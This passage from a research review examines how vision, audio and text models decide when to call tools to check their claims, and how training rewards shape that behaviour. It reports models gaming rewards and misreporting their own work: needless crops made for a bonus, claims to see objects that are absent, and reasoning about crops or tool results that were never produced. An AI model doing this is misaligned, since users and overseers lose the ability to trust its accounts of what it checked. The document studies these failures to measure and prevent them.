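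Models with low proactivity probably missed many opportunities to check. No model in the original comparison passed more than 19% of the tasks, so a model that used tools in under 20% of them must have failed at least 60% of all tasks without calling a tool. It is unknown how many of those failures a check would have prevented.

High proactivity is harder to interpret. The developers kept a task only if at least two of three leading models had failed it, so a model loses little by always calling a tool. More calls also didn't guarantee better results. OpenAI's o3 made 16,116 calls, or about 13 per task, but did worse than GPT-5, which made 10,212. Removing tools lowered GPT-5's performance by 11% to 14% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.7%.

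Wang, Peng and colleagues studied crop-and-zoom models on questions that models can mostly answer without tools. The table gives the models' results on V*, the test of small details.

| Model | Attempts with at least one crop | Right without tools | Right with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 81% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 87% | 82.0% | 86.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 90% | 82.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95% | 84.2% | 91.1% |

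Qwen3-VL-8B cropped in almost every attempt, although it would have answered most of the questions correctly without cropping. It already strongly favoured the right option before 64% of its crops. This is direct evidence that the model makes needless checks, at least on this kind of question. However, these runs used a system prompt for tool use, so they don't reliably show whether it would check without being asked.

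Wang, Peng and colleagues also looked at what the models wrote before their first crop. In about 58% of the attempts where the model was already sure of the right answer or no crop provided useful evidence, this reasoning had already settled on the final answer. The model then cropped after making a claim, as it would when checking, but the crops did little to test the claim.

*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) instead judges each call, measuring the share that were both necessary and used in the answer. The share was 69.0% for SenseNova-MARS-8B, an existing model, and 78.8% for a model trained with a reward for gathering necessary evidence. But a call can be necessary for a first reading without testing any claim, and the measure can't detect calls the model should have made but didn't. Finding those requires examining failures, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues did when they labeled cases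 "tool not called" if an available tool could have supplied the missing evidence.

### Tests of whether to call a tool at all

Research on text-only tasks has measured the decision to use a tool more carefully. *When2Call* (2025) gives a model a request, some tools and several possible responses, and scores whether it ranks the right one highest. Sometimes none of the tools fits the request, and the right response is not to call one. Even large models struggled. The multiple-choice format makes the decision easy to score, but it lists a tool call among the options, so it doesn't test whether a model would check without being offered that choice.

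Wu and colleagues came closer to the four-condition design. They ran the same questions with no tool, with required tool use, and with the model free to choose whether to use the tool. They then calculated the score of an ideal policy that uses the tool only where it turned out to help. In one task, models had to describe people, places and other things mentioned in real chats, with web search as the tool.

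GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it chose for itself whether to search. The ideal policy, which picks the better of the two results after seeing both, would have scored 0.94. Some of that gap is probably noise, because the ideal policy chooses with hindsight. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the questions, close to the ideal policy's 39%, but it apparently searched on the wrong ones. Random choice at the same rate would have done about as well.

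Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted missed and needless tool calls separately. They gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each without tools, and counted a calculator as needed for a problem if the model got it wrong at least once. They then made the calculator available. The check rates below follow from their counts.

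| Model | Used the calculator when needed | Used it when not needed | Wrong decision overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly decided whether to call a tool at about the same rate, but most of Qwen's errors were needless calls, while most of Llama's were skipped calls that it needed. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator more often when it didn't need it than when it did. A model's most common error can also change with the subject. On factual questions with a search tool, Qwen3-8B skipped needed calls more often than it made needless ones.

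Cheng and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to predict from each model's internal state whether it needed the tool and whether it was about to call it. In most of the wrong decisions, the internal state correctly indicated whether the tool was needed, but the model didn't act accordingly. If the same is true of perceptual claims, training might only have to connect an existing signal to the decision to check. The need for a tool may be easier to recognize in arithmetic, though, because large numbers make a problem look hard, while a model can mishear a note that seems easy.

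Models skip necessary tool calls even when they have instructions on when to make them. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks that required a tool and 250 that didn't, with a system prompt that explained when to use one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 skipped the tool in 15.6% of the tasks that required it, and GPT-5.4 Mini in 14.2%. Neither called a tool in the tasks that didn't require one, whereas Llama-3.1-8B called one in 98% of them.

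The benchmark also measures how models respond to contrary evidence. In the tasks that required a tool, the tool's result contradicted what the model was likely to remember. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the result in 4.4% of these tasks, GPT-5.4 Mini in 5.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B in 30%. The Llama model called tools in almost every task but used them poorly. Soni counts an answer as correct when it adopts the tool's value, so these scores can't show whether a model trusts tools too much.

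Models show similar gaps on visual tasks for robots. In *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026), the weakest open model recognised only 31% of the cases that needed a tool.

### Do language models look for disconfirming evidence?

A high check rate is of little use if the model only looks for evidence that supports its claim. Psychologists have studied this habit in people since 1960, when Peter Wason introduced the 2-4-6 task. Participants learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to identify it. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tested it with 8, 10, 12. That triple fit their guess, but it also fit the real rule, which was any three increasing numbers. Testing 1, 2, 3 would have refuted the guess, because that triple fits the rule without being even numbers going up by two.

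In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a version of this task, with several hidden rules and up to 45 rounds. They recorded whether each triple a model tested contradicted its current guess or fitted it. In Wason's study, the 6 of 29 people who got the rule right on their first announcement had made 1.79 contradicting tests for every fitting one, and the others had made 0.24. The models' ratios ranged from 0.14 for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B without thinking.

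More reasoning didn't make the models more inclined to seek contradictions. Thinking mode lowered the ratio for all three sizes of Qwen3, from 0.50 to 0.14 for the largest. Yet the largest model found the rule more often in thinking mode, in 41% of games instead of 33%. Among models of each type, those with a higher ratio tended to succeed more often, but the better models may have been better at both seeking contradictions and finding the rule.

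Changing the instructions gives stronger evidence. One prompt told the models to construct a triple that was the opposite of the last one in some respect. Another told them to find two complementary rules instead of one. The six models that reasoned at length found the rule in 42% of games on average with the original instructions, 55% with the first new prompt and 57% with the second. The five that answered directly improved from 19% to 25% with the first but fell to 13% with the second. So at least the reasoning models could look for disconfirming evidence more often than they did on their own.

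The ratio would need adapting for perceptual claims, because a check meant to confirm a claim can also refute it. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the real rule is the narrower "increasing by two", the triple 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but gets a "no". Similarly, a model might measure a note's frequency to confirm that it is A4 (440 Hz), but a peak at 392 Hz would refute the claim. The refutation share handles this better because it depends on what the check could reveal, not on which result the model predicted.

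### The missing benchmark

No published benchmark seems to score unprompted falsification attempts on perceptual claims directly. The table shows which parts existing evaluations cover.

| Evaluation | Material | Check rate by need | Asked against unasked | Could refute the claim | Revision after contrary results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Bench | Images | No | No | No | No |
| VTC-Bench | Images | Overall call rate only | Accuracy under two prompts | No | No |
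| VisualToolBench | Images | Overall call rate only | No | No | No |
| Wang, Peng and colleagues | Images | Needless crops | No | Effect of each crop on the answer | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Text | Yes | Forced against free choice | No | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Text | Yes | No | No | No |
| Soni | Text | Yes, with instructions | No | No | Yes |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | Number rules | No | Yes | Approximately | No |

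The image benchmarks provide little information about when a check is needed, and the evaluations that measure this best use text. A developer could probably combine the two approaches by taking the measurable tasks from TIR-Bench, adding easy items and matched twins, and running them in the four conditions. The gap between asked and unasked behaviour could be large, judging by how much a user's request to look again helped the thinking models in VisualSwap.

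### Commercial models

Developers mostly publish scores with and without tools. The table includes results that Zhu, Dong and colleagues measured with a code tool. The Claude scores come from jc-aiwiki, an unofficial wiki, and are for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts.

| Model | Benchmark | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | VTC-Bench | 36.0% | 44.6% |
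| Gemini 3 Flash | VTC-Bench | 46.5% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | VTC-Bench | 44.4% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | CharXiv | 80.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | CharXiv | 88.9% | 93.5% |

Tools helped all five models. On CharXiv, they removed a net 48% of Opus 4.8's errors and 41% of Fable 5's, so Fable 5 gained less mostly because it had fewer errors to correct. None of these scores measures how often the model used its tools to check an answer it already had.

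Google has given the clearest public description of which visual tools a model uses unprompted. Its Agentic Vision feature lets Gemini 3 Flash write and run code to crop, rotate or annotate an image, then inspect the result before answering. According to The Decoder, Google reported that the feature improved results on various vision benchmarks by 5% to 10%. At launch, the model decided for itself when to zoom, but 9to5Google reported that rotating images and doing visual maths could still require an "explicit prompt nudge". Google said it planned to remove the need for these prompts.

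This suggests that the gap between asked and unasked behaviour depends on the type of check, and that a test with only crops would have overestimated how readily Gemini 3 Flash checks its claims. Later models may differ. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, the pass rate on VisualToolBench rose from 18.7% for the thinking version of GPT-5 to 29.2% for GPT-5.4 and 44.8% for Muse Spark 1.1. However, the leaderboard doesn't measure whether these models check more.

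A model can also describe a check that it never ran. Anthropic rated misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5, including deception, as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, but this rating is too broad to show how often a model falsely claims to have enlarged an image. In Soni's text tasks that required a tool, each of the 19 ranked models added invented details to a real tool result in at most 2.4% of its answers. Soni left two other models out of the ranking because they wrote answers in the style of a tool result without a properly executed call. This may have been a formatting problem rather than a false claim, but a user who saw only the answer couldn't have told the difference. An evaluation therefore has to count checks from the log of executed calls, not from the model's own account.

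## How are models taught to start checking, and how are empty checks prevented?

An outcome reward is given only for correct answers, so it should teach a model to check when checking makes a correct answer more likely. But early in training, a model that has rarely used image tools often does worse by checking than by answering directly, because it crops the wrong region, writes code that fails, or misreads the image it gets back.

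GRPO then makes tool calls rarer. Suppose that a share s of the rollouts on a question use a tool and are right with probability p_T, while direct answers are right with probability p_D. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is s·p_T + (1 − s)·p_D. The expected reward of a rollout with a tool call, minus that average, is

(1 − s)(p_T − p_D)

Suppose a tenth of rollouts use the tool and are right 50% of the time, while direct answers are right 60% of the time. Average accuracy is then 0.59, so tool rollouts score −0.09 relative to the average. Their relative score stays negative as long as they are less accurate than direct answers, so training discourages tool calls. With fewer calls, the model gets less practice, and its accuracy with the tool has little chance to catch up. *Pixel Reasoner* (2025), which trains models to use image operations while they reason, calls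 this "the learning trap".

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, started reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B without demonstrations. Early rollouts with code were right less often than direct answers, and the model soon reasoned almost entirely in text. Its average score on perception benchmarks still rose from 62.8% to 67.0%, so a developer who watched only accuracy would not have noticed that the model had almost stopped using code.

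Zhou and colleagues saw the same decline in tool use. They suggest it happened because their visual questions didn't strictly require tools and because processed images looked unlike the pictures the model had seen in earlier training.

### Demonstrations before reinforcement learning

A common remedy is to fine-tune the model on demonstrations first, which researchers call a cold start. If a demonstration answers question Q with steps a₁, a₂ and so on, and the tools return results o₁, o₂ and so on, training minimises

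−Σ log P(a_t | Q, earlier steps, earlier results)

This makes each demonstrated step more likely, given everything before it. The model learns to write tool calls and to continue from their results, but not to predict the results.

The demonstrations can also teach models when a tool is suitable. When Zhou and colleagues added to each demonstration one or two sentences about whether the task suited visual tools, the average score in their comparison rose from 78.3% to 80.9%.

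Demonstrations alone don't make the tool useful. Hou and colleagues used 333,000 from the training data of *Thyme* (2025), a system in which the model writes image-processing code, runs it in a sandbox and reasons from the output. After this stage, their model scored 61.7% on perception, slightly less than before. Reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy then raised the score to 67.5%, but the model eventually drifted back to reasoning in text, which the demonstrations had delayed but not prevented.

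Even a lasting habit of checking may add little to a model's scores. Zhou and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model averaged 65.7% when trained with tools and 60.6% when trained by reinforcement learning without them. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4% either way.

### Bonuses for using a tool

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, skipped the demonstrations and paid the model for using its crop-and-zoom tool. The reward for a rollout τ is

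R(τ) = R_acc(τ) + R_format(τ) + 1[R_acc(τ) > 0] · R_tool(τ)

R_acc rewards a right answer, and R_format penalises badly structured output. The factor 1[R_acc(τ) > 0] is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, so a rollout gets the bonus R_tool only if it makes at least one crop and answers correctly. For the questions about small details, Zheng and colleagues kept only those the model could answer when given the correct region, so that early crops were more likely to be rewarded.

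The table shows the percentage of right answers for each of three versions of the reward on V* and on HR-Bench, a test with very large photographs.

| Tool bonus | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| For any crop | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| For a crop and a right answer | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Without a bonus, the model soon stopped cropping. With a bonus for any crop, it kept making a few crops but didn't develop further. With the conditional bonus, it cropped more and more until about step 45 of 80, then made fewer crops and placed them better. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to crop only when needed.

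Later measurements cast doubt on that conclusion. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the released DeepEyes model with its official settings. The model used the tool on at least 99.9% of questions in each of three tests. On V*, it scored 81.8% with the tool and 83.8% without it. The prompt includes an instruction to zoom "if needed", so these calls aren't strictly unprompted either.

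Giving the bonus only for right answers can't prevent empty checks, because the model can answer an easy question correctly without the crop. Suppose all four rollouts on a question are right and two include a crop. With a bonus of b, the rewards are 1 + b, 1 + b, 1 and 1. The mean is 1 + b/2 and the standard deviation is b/2, so GRPO gives the rollouts with crops an advantage of +1 and the direct answers −1. Because b cancels out, even a tiny bonus pushes the model toward cropping as strongly as if the crops had made the difference between right and wrong, whatever the crops show.

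*Pixel Reasoner* uses a "curiosity" bonus that depends on how rare tool use is. If s is the share of rollouts on a question that use an image operation, and H is a target share, each of those rollouts earns a bonus proportional to

max(H − s, 0)

With a target of 30%, the bonus is 0.2 when 10% of the rollouts use an operation, and zero once 30% do. It keeps the model practising with the tool while the tool still lowers its accuracy.

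A model can need many training updates before using tools helps it. *Pixel Reasoner* describes a model that had already learned from demonstrations, whose rate of tool use fell for about 50 updates and stayed level for another 150. The model began to benefit from its image operations only after about 200 updates. The paper also describes training in which a model used image operations more and more while ignoring their results, so a rising rate of tool use may only mean more empty checks.

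### Do the crops show the right thing?

Hou and colleagues devised a test for one kind of empty check. For each V* question that a model answered correctly, they gave GPT-4o the question and the model's crops, and asked whether each crop clearly showed an object mentioned in the question. The answer passed if at least one crop did. DeepEyes passed on 57% of its correct answers and Pixel Reasoner on 43%. In the rest, no crop clearly showed such an object, so the model must have used the full image, the answer options or a guess.

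The table shows fuller results from the appendix to *CodeV*, as percentages of all questions. "Both" means the answer was right and at least one crop showed a relevant object.

| Model | V*, right answer | V*, both | HR-Bench 4K, both | HR-Bench 8K, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 7.6 |
| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
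| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 33.5 | 13.3 |

DeepEyes and CodeV have the same accuracy on V*, but CodeV supports far more of its answers with a relevant crop. The largest photographs are a problem for every model. CodeV answered 71.3% of the HR-Bench 8K questions correctly, but fewer than a fifth of those correct answers came with a relevant crop.

Thyme's low scores have a different cause. It called a tool in fewer than 10% of its rollouts, and Hou and colleagues found that it often reasoned about a "cropped image" without having made one.

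The test passes a crop that shows anything the question mentions, so for a question about a cup on a table, a crop of the table might be enough. The test would also fail some good checks. If a model believes that a photograph contains a dog and crops the place where it thinks the dog is, finding only grass there refutes the claim, but the crop fails because it doesn't show a dog. This matters little on V*, where the objects in the questions exist, but it would matter in a test of false claims.

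### Rewarding what the tool returns

Hou and colleagues trained CodeV with a method called Tool-Aware Policy Optimization (TAPO), which scores the tool's output as well as the answer:

R(τ) = λ_acc · r_acc(τ) + λ_tool · r_tool(τ)

r_acc measures whether the answer is right, and r_tool is the average score of the rollout's tool calls. The weight λ_tool is smaller than λ_acc, so a right answer counts for more than good tool calls.

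A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each tool call. It receives the question and the tool's output, but not the code or reasoning of the model being trained, because early experiments showed that judging those directly was expensive and unreliable. Hiding them also keeps the model being trained from raising its score by describing a useless crop persuasively.

The prompt in the appendix to *CodeV* assigns a score of 1 to a crop that clearly shows at least one object from the question, 0.5 to a partial match and 0.25 to a mismatch. Obvious misuse, such as saving an image as a scratchpad, gets a negative score. For questions that need no visual search, the tool reward stays near zero unless the model misuses the tool, so the model gains almost nothing from an unnecessary call.

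With TAPO, a correct answer reached using a relevant crop earns a higher reward than one reached using an irrelevant crop, whereas DeepEyes gives both the same bonus. TAPO also subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a small difference in the tool reward stays small.

But a mismatched crop still gets 0.25, so it may score slightly higher than no crop at all. Because the scores are averaged, adding useless calls to a good one lowers the total, but averaging can also discourage a careful search. A model that finds the object at once gets a tool score of 1. If it looks in the wrong place first and then corrects itself, it gets (0.25 + 1) / 2, or about 0.63.

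The table shows average scores from the ablations, in which Hou and colleagues left out or replaced parts of the training.

| Training | Reasoning | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 49.7 | 62.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without demonstrations | 52.9 | 67.0 |
| Demonstrations only | 47.7 | 61.7 |
| Demonstrations, then accuracy reward | 51.2 | 67.5 |
| The same with a consistency reward | 50.4 | 67.6 |
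| Demonstrations, then TAPO with GPT-5-nano as judge | 52.4 | 68.7 |
| Demonstrations, then TAPO with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as judge | 54.2 | 69.7 |

Compared with the accuracy reward, TAPO raised the perception score by 2.2 points and the reasoning score by 3.0. The reasoning gain shrank by more than half with the other judge, so the method's results depend on which judge scores the crops. The accuracy gain is also modest compared with the change in tool use. The model trained with the accuracy reward gradually stopped using its tools, while CodeV used one on about 91% of V* questions.

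*CodeV* reports that its model was right on 65% of the V* questions it answered without a tool, 86% of those it answered with one call and 88% of those with two. These figures don't prove that the calls caused the higher accuracy, because the questions in each group may differ in difficulty, but they do show that skipping the tool was not a sign that a question was easy.

### Does the model use what the crop shows?

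A crop can show the right object and still have no influence on the answer. To test for this, Hou and colleagues tampered with every image that the tools returned on V*. They masked it, replaced it with noise or a random crop from elsewhere in the picture, or removed it. The table shows the percentage of questions on which random crops changed each model's behaviour.

| Model | Reasoning changed | Later tool calls changed | Answer changed |
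|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Reasoner | 28.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| DeepEyes | 5.2 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| CodeV | 82.7 | 44.5 | 8.9 |

DeepEyes almost always continued as if there had been no tampering. CodeV often tried another crop or reasoned differently, but its answer changed on fewer than 10% of questions under all four kinds of tampering. When its crops were useless, it often switched to text reasoning or answered directly, and usually reached the same answer, so it rarely depended on its tools for these questions.

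A model can also react to a crop in the wrong way. Zhao and colleagues replaced each model's first crop with either a correct crop of the target object or a random crop that didn't contain it. A language model then judged whether the next piece of reasoning stated that the object was visible. FaithTwI is their own model.

| Model | Denied an object that was there | Claimed to see an object that wasn't |
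|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% |

DeepEyes's outputs described the object as visible in nearly every crop and in 97.6% of plain grey images. The likelihood ratio of such a description is 98.4 / 98.8, or almost 1, so it provides almost no evidence that the object is present.

CodeV has the opposite problem. Its training rewarded crops that show the object, yet it usually denied that the object was there. Its reports that the object is present are strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 17, but it makes them for only 12% of the crops that show the object. Its denials have a ratio of about 0.9, so they are little evidence either way. The denial rate was similar, at 84.1%, with the model's own crops instead of substituted ones.

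This result affects how to interpret the tampering study, because a model whose reasoning changes with the crop may still misread it. However, the audit covers only the first response after a crop, and CodeV sometimes denies seeing an object, zooms again and then answers correctly.

### Training on questions that need the crop

Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes' training to find out when the false claims arise. Over 80 steps, the model's accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate at which it claimed to see absent objects rose from 51.7% to 100%. With tools, the final model scored 85.5%, only 2.2 points more than without them.

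Their explanation is that the model learned to answer more and more training questions from the full image. It kept making crops, but could misread them without losing reward. Better crops wouldn't fix this, and CodeV's denials support that view.

Their remedy is to choose the training questions according to what the model can currently do. Before using a question, they have the model answer it several times from the whole image and several times with the correct crop added, without any tool calls. They keep the question if

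accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum gain. They repeat the comparison throughout training, so a question drops out once the model can answer it without the crop. Only 22.6% of the questions they checked passed. In training, the model doesn't receive the correct crop and has to find the region itself.

The software makes some questions unanswerable by blurring or covering the part of the image that holds the evidence. The model then earns the reward only by stating that the answer can't be determined. Other images have the same edits in irrelevant places, so the model can't rely on edits as a sign that a question is unanswerable.

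Training begins with a cold start, which fine-tunes the model on 1,000 demonstrations. In some, the first crop misses the object, and the model notices and tries elsewhere. The model isn't trained on the call that missed, so it learns to recover from a bad crop without learning to make one.

FaithTwI correctly stated whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time. The table shows what happened when Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method. The HaloQuest benchmark tests whether models invent visual content.

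| Version | Object recognised as present or absent | HaloQuest |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.5% | 70.7% |
| No question selection and no extra reward for direct answers | 91.9% | 62.0% |
| No unanswerable questions | 91.5% | 31.7% |
| No demonstrations | 51.9% | 34.2% |

The demonstrations had by far the largest effect on whether the model read its crops correctly. Question selection helped, but recognition was already above 90% without it, so the ablations only partly support the explanation. Easy questions may let a model ignore its crops, but hard questions don't seem to teach it to read them unless it has seen examples of failed crops.

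Selection was more important for sustaining tool use. Zhao and colleagues also reward the model for answering correctly without the tool when it can. With that reward but without selection, tool use fell below 1% by step 24 of 40. With both, the model still used the tool in 88.8% of rollouts at the end of training. On HR-Bench 8K, the final model scored 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it.

### A relevant result may not test the claim

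TAPO's judge scores a tool result on whether it provides useful evidence for the question, which is different from whether it could have shown the model's claim to be wrong. Suppose a model reads a distant sign as "Exit 14", but it could also be "Exit 41". A crop of the sign is relevant, so it gets the full score even if the digits are too blurred to tell the two readings apart. A spectrum of an audio clip too short to distinguish A2 from B-flat 2 could pass in the same way.

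The judge can't detect this because it isn't given the claim the model is testing. Including the claim would mean showing the judge some of the model's own text, which TAPO avoids for good reason. For measurements, a developer could replace the judge with matched items, as for the refutation share, and give no reward for a call that returns the same output on both items in a pair.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is mainly suited to image operations such as cropping. Zhao and colleagues use unanswerable questions and demonstrations of missed crops, which come closer to training falsification because the model has to recognise when the evidence isn't there. But to falsify a claim, the model also has to notice evidence for something else.

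### Training a model to reject bad evidence

*Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge the results its tools return. The method, Self-Verification via Reinforcement Learning (SVRL), deals with questions that need both an image and a web search. For example, a user shows the model a photograph of a bird and asks how long its eggs take to hatch. The model has to identify the bird as a pied crow, look up the species, and find the answer, 18 to 19 days, among pages that may be about other crows.

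After each search, the model writes a 1 for every result it considers useful and a 0 for every other. During training, GPT-5 labels the same results with knowledge of the right answer, and the reward depends partly on how well the two sets of labels agree. GPT-5 isn't involved after training. The full reward is

r = (1 − α) · r_acc · r_svrl + α · r_fmt

r_svrl = r_aware · r_count · r_qalign · r_salign

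Here r_acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r_fmt scores the format, and α is 0.1. The four factors of r_svrl are:

- r_aware, which falls to 0.1 if the model searches on a question it could already answer without searching
- r_count, the share of the requested search queries that are valid and different from each other
- r_qalign, the agreement with GPT-5 on which queries are useful
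- r_salign, the agreement with GPT-5 on which results are useful

In one example from Sathish and colleagues, the model answers correctly with factors of 1, 3/4, 1 and 1/3. The product of the factors is 1/4, so with perfect formatting the reward is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1, or 0.325. A right answer with perfect factors would receive 1, and a wrong answer at most 0.1.

Multiplying the factors by r_acc prevents the model from earning points for good-looking searches that end in a wrong answer. Sathish and colleagues found that the model exploited bonuses more easily when they were added instead of multiplied. When a language model judged correctness, the model being trained began to give long, hedged answers or several answers at once. When it was rewarded for good queries but not penalized for needless searches, it searched on 97.6% of the questions in the main test. As with DeepEyes, requiring a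 right answer wasn't enough to prevent tool calls made for the bonus.

Sathish and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 questions. The comparison model had the same tools and a simpler reward for accuracy, format and searching sparingly.

| Benchmark | Right, simpler reward | Right, SVRL | Searched, simpler reward | Searched, SVRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA | 56.4% | 65.3% | 80.3% | 61.3% |
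| InfoSeek | 55.1% | 64.7% | 59.7% | 59.2% |
| MMSearch | 53.8% | 60.3% | 88.5% | 82.0% |
| LiveVQA | 48.4% | 57.8% | 76.2% | 48.6% |
| SimpleVQA | 57.4% | 58.3% | 42.5% | 27.0% |

The model answered more questions correctly with fewer searches. Sathish and colleagues report that, among its wrong answers on FVQA and InfoSeek, the share in which it had skipped a needed search fell from 12.6% to 2.7%.

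It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from rejecting bad evidence. The paper's supplement compares the model's labels with GPT-5's on 5,490 results. The model rejected only 82 of the 2,933 results that GPT-5 considered useful, but it also accepted most of those GPT-5 considered noise (1,495 of 2,557). A rejection is therefore strong evidence that a result is useless, but an approval is only weak evidence that it is useful, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

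Using good evidence also remained difficult. Even after a good query returned at least one useful result, the model answered wrongly 29.1% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the model trained with the simpler reward. When GPT-5 filtered queries and results at answer time, instead of the model being trained to do so, the system scored 60.6% on FVQA, compared with 59.9% for a version trained only to avoid needless searches. This suggests that filtering alone adds little, and that the training also improved the queries or the way the model combined its results.

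### How far this carries over to perception

SVRL trains a model to judge web pages, not to check its own perceptual claims. If the model mistakes the pied crow for a collared crow, it can search for the wrong species and correctly label the pages it finds as relevant to that species. An image search might expose the mistake, but SVRL doesn't specifically reward the model for looking for a result that contradicts its identification.

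The approach would need some changes to train perceptual checks. The model could label each result as supporting the claim, contradicting it or inconclusive, rather than as useful or useless. For synthetic notes or drawings, a program could produce the correct labels, because it has the true pitch or length and the accuracy of the measurement. This would remove the need for GPT-5, whose labels may be biased.

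The training data would also need to include bad tool results. Web searches already return many of these, as nearly 45% of the results an earlier search model retrieved were irrelevant. But a script that measures a clean recording is almost always right, so a model trained only on clean recordings could earn full reward by accepting every measurement. Developers would have to add noisy recordings, crops of the wrong region and measurements too coarse to settle the question.

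The reward would still fail to credit some good checks. SVRL multiplies everything by r_acc, so a model that correctly rejects a misleading measurement but fails to find the right answer gets no more reward than one that accepted the measurement. Declining to answer is often the best response to a failed check of a perceptual claim, so the reward would have to count a justified refusal as a success, as Zhao and colleagues do with their unanswerable questions.

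## How can a reward pay only for checks that improve the answer?

The rewards for tool calls described so far depend on the final answer or on what the tool returned. Neither shows whether the model would have been right without the call. A more direct method is to have the model answer each training question with and without the tool and to base the reward on the difference in correctness. The reward is positive when the call corrects a wrong answer and negative when it spoils a right one.

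Two audio systems from February 2026, AuTAgent and AudioRouter, use this idea. In both, a trained model called a router receives the question and the recording and chooses the tools. A second model answers the question, and its weights stay frozen during training.

In *AuTAgent*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how much a good choice of tools could help. They gave Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, an older open audio language model, six tools for speech recognition, emotion recognition, chords, tempo, pitch and sound classification. They tested it on MMAU test-mini, which has multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds.

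| Tools used | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| All six on every question | 40.9% |
| Tempo estimation on every question | 52.2% |
| The best single tool for each question | 66.1% |

Irrelevant results clearly did harm, since using every tool lowered the score by nine points. No router could fully reach the 66.1% ceiling, because a question counts as solved if any of six attempts was right, and some multiple-choice answers are right by luck.

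### AudioRouter's rewards

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AudioRouter*, compare the frozen model's answers with and without the chosen tool and reward the router as follows.

| Router's choice | Answer without the tool | Answer with the tool | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a tool | Wrong | Right | +5 |
| Call a tool | Right | Wrong | −5 |
| Call a tool | Right | Right | −0.1 |
| Call a tool | Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
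| Answer directly | Right | | +1 |
| Answer directly | Wrong | | −1 |

These numbers imply a threshold for calling a tool. As before, q is the chance that the direct answer is wrong, f the fix rate and b the break rate. The expected reward for a call is

5[qf − (1 − q)b] − 0.1[1 − qf − (1 − q)b]

and the expected reward for answering directly is (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q. With a fix rate of 0.5 and a break rate of 0.05, the call is worth 2.795q − 0.345. The two are equal when q = 1.345 / 4.795, so a call pays once the chance of error passes about 28%. If only accuracy counted, the break-even point would be b / (f + b), or 9%.

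The rewards therefore discourage many useful calls. At q = 20%, a call would raise accuracy by six percentage points, but its expected reward is 0.21, compared with 0.60 for answering directly. A router that follows these rewards behaves as if a call were about a tenth as bad as a wrong answer.

The rewards have the opposite effect on hopeless questions, which the answering model gets wrong with or without the tool. A useless call gets −0.1 and a direct answer gets −1, so the router gets a higher reward by calling a tool that can't help. Once q exceeds 55%, calling even a tool that never changes any answer gives a higher expected reward, which encourages useless checks on the hardest questions.

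*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) avoids this problem. It trains a vision model with separate modes for zooming and answering directly. The tool reward is −0.5 for a wrong answer after zooming and 0 for a wrong direct answer, so on a question it would get wrong either way, the model gets a higher tool reward by answering directly.

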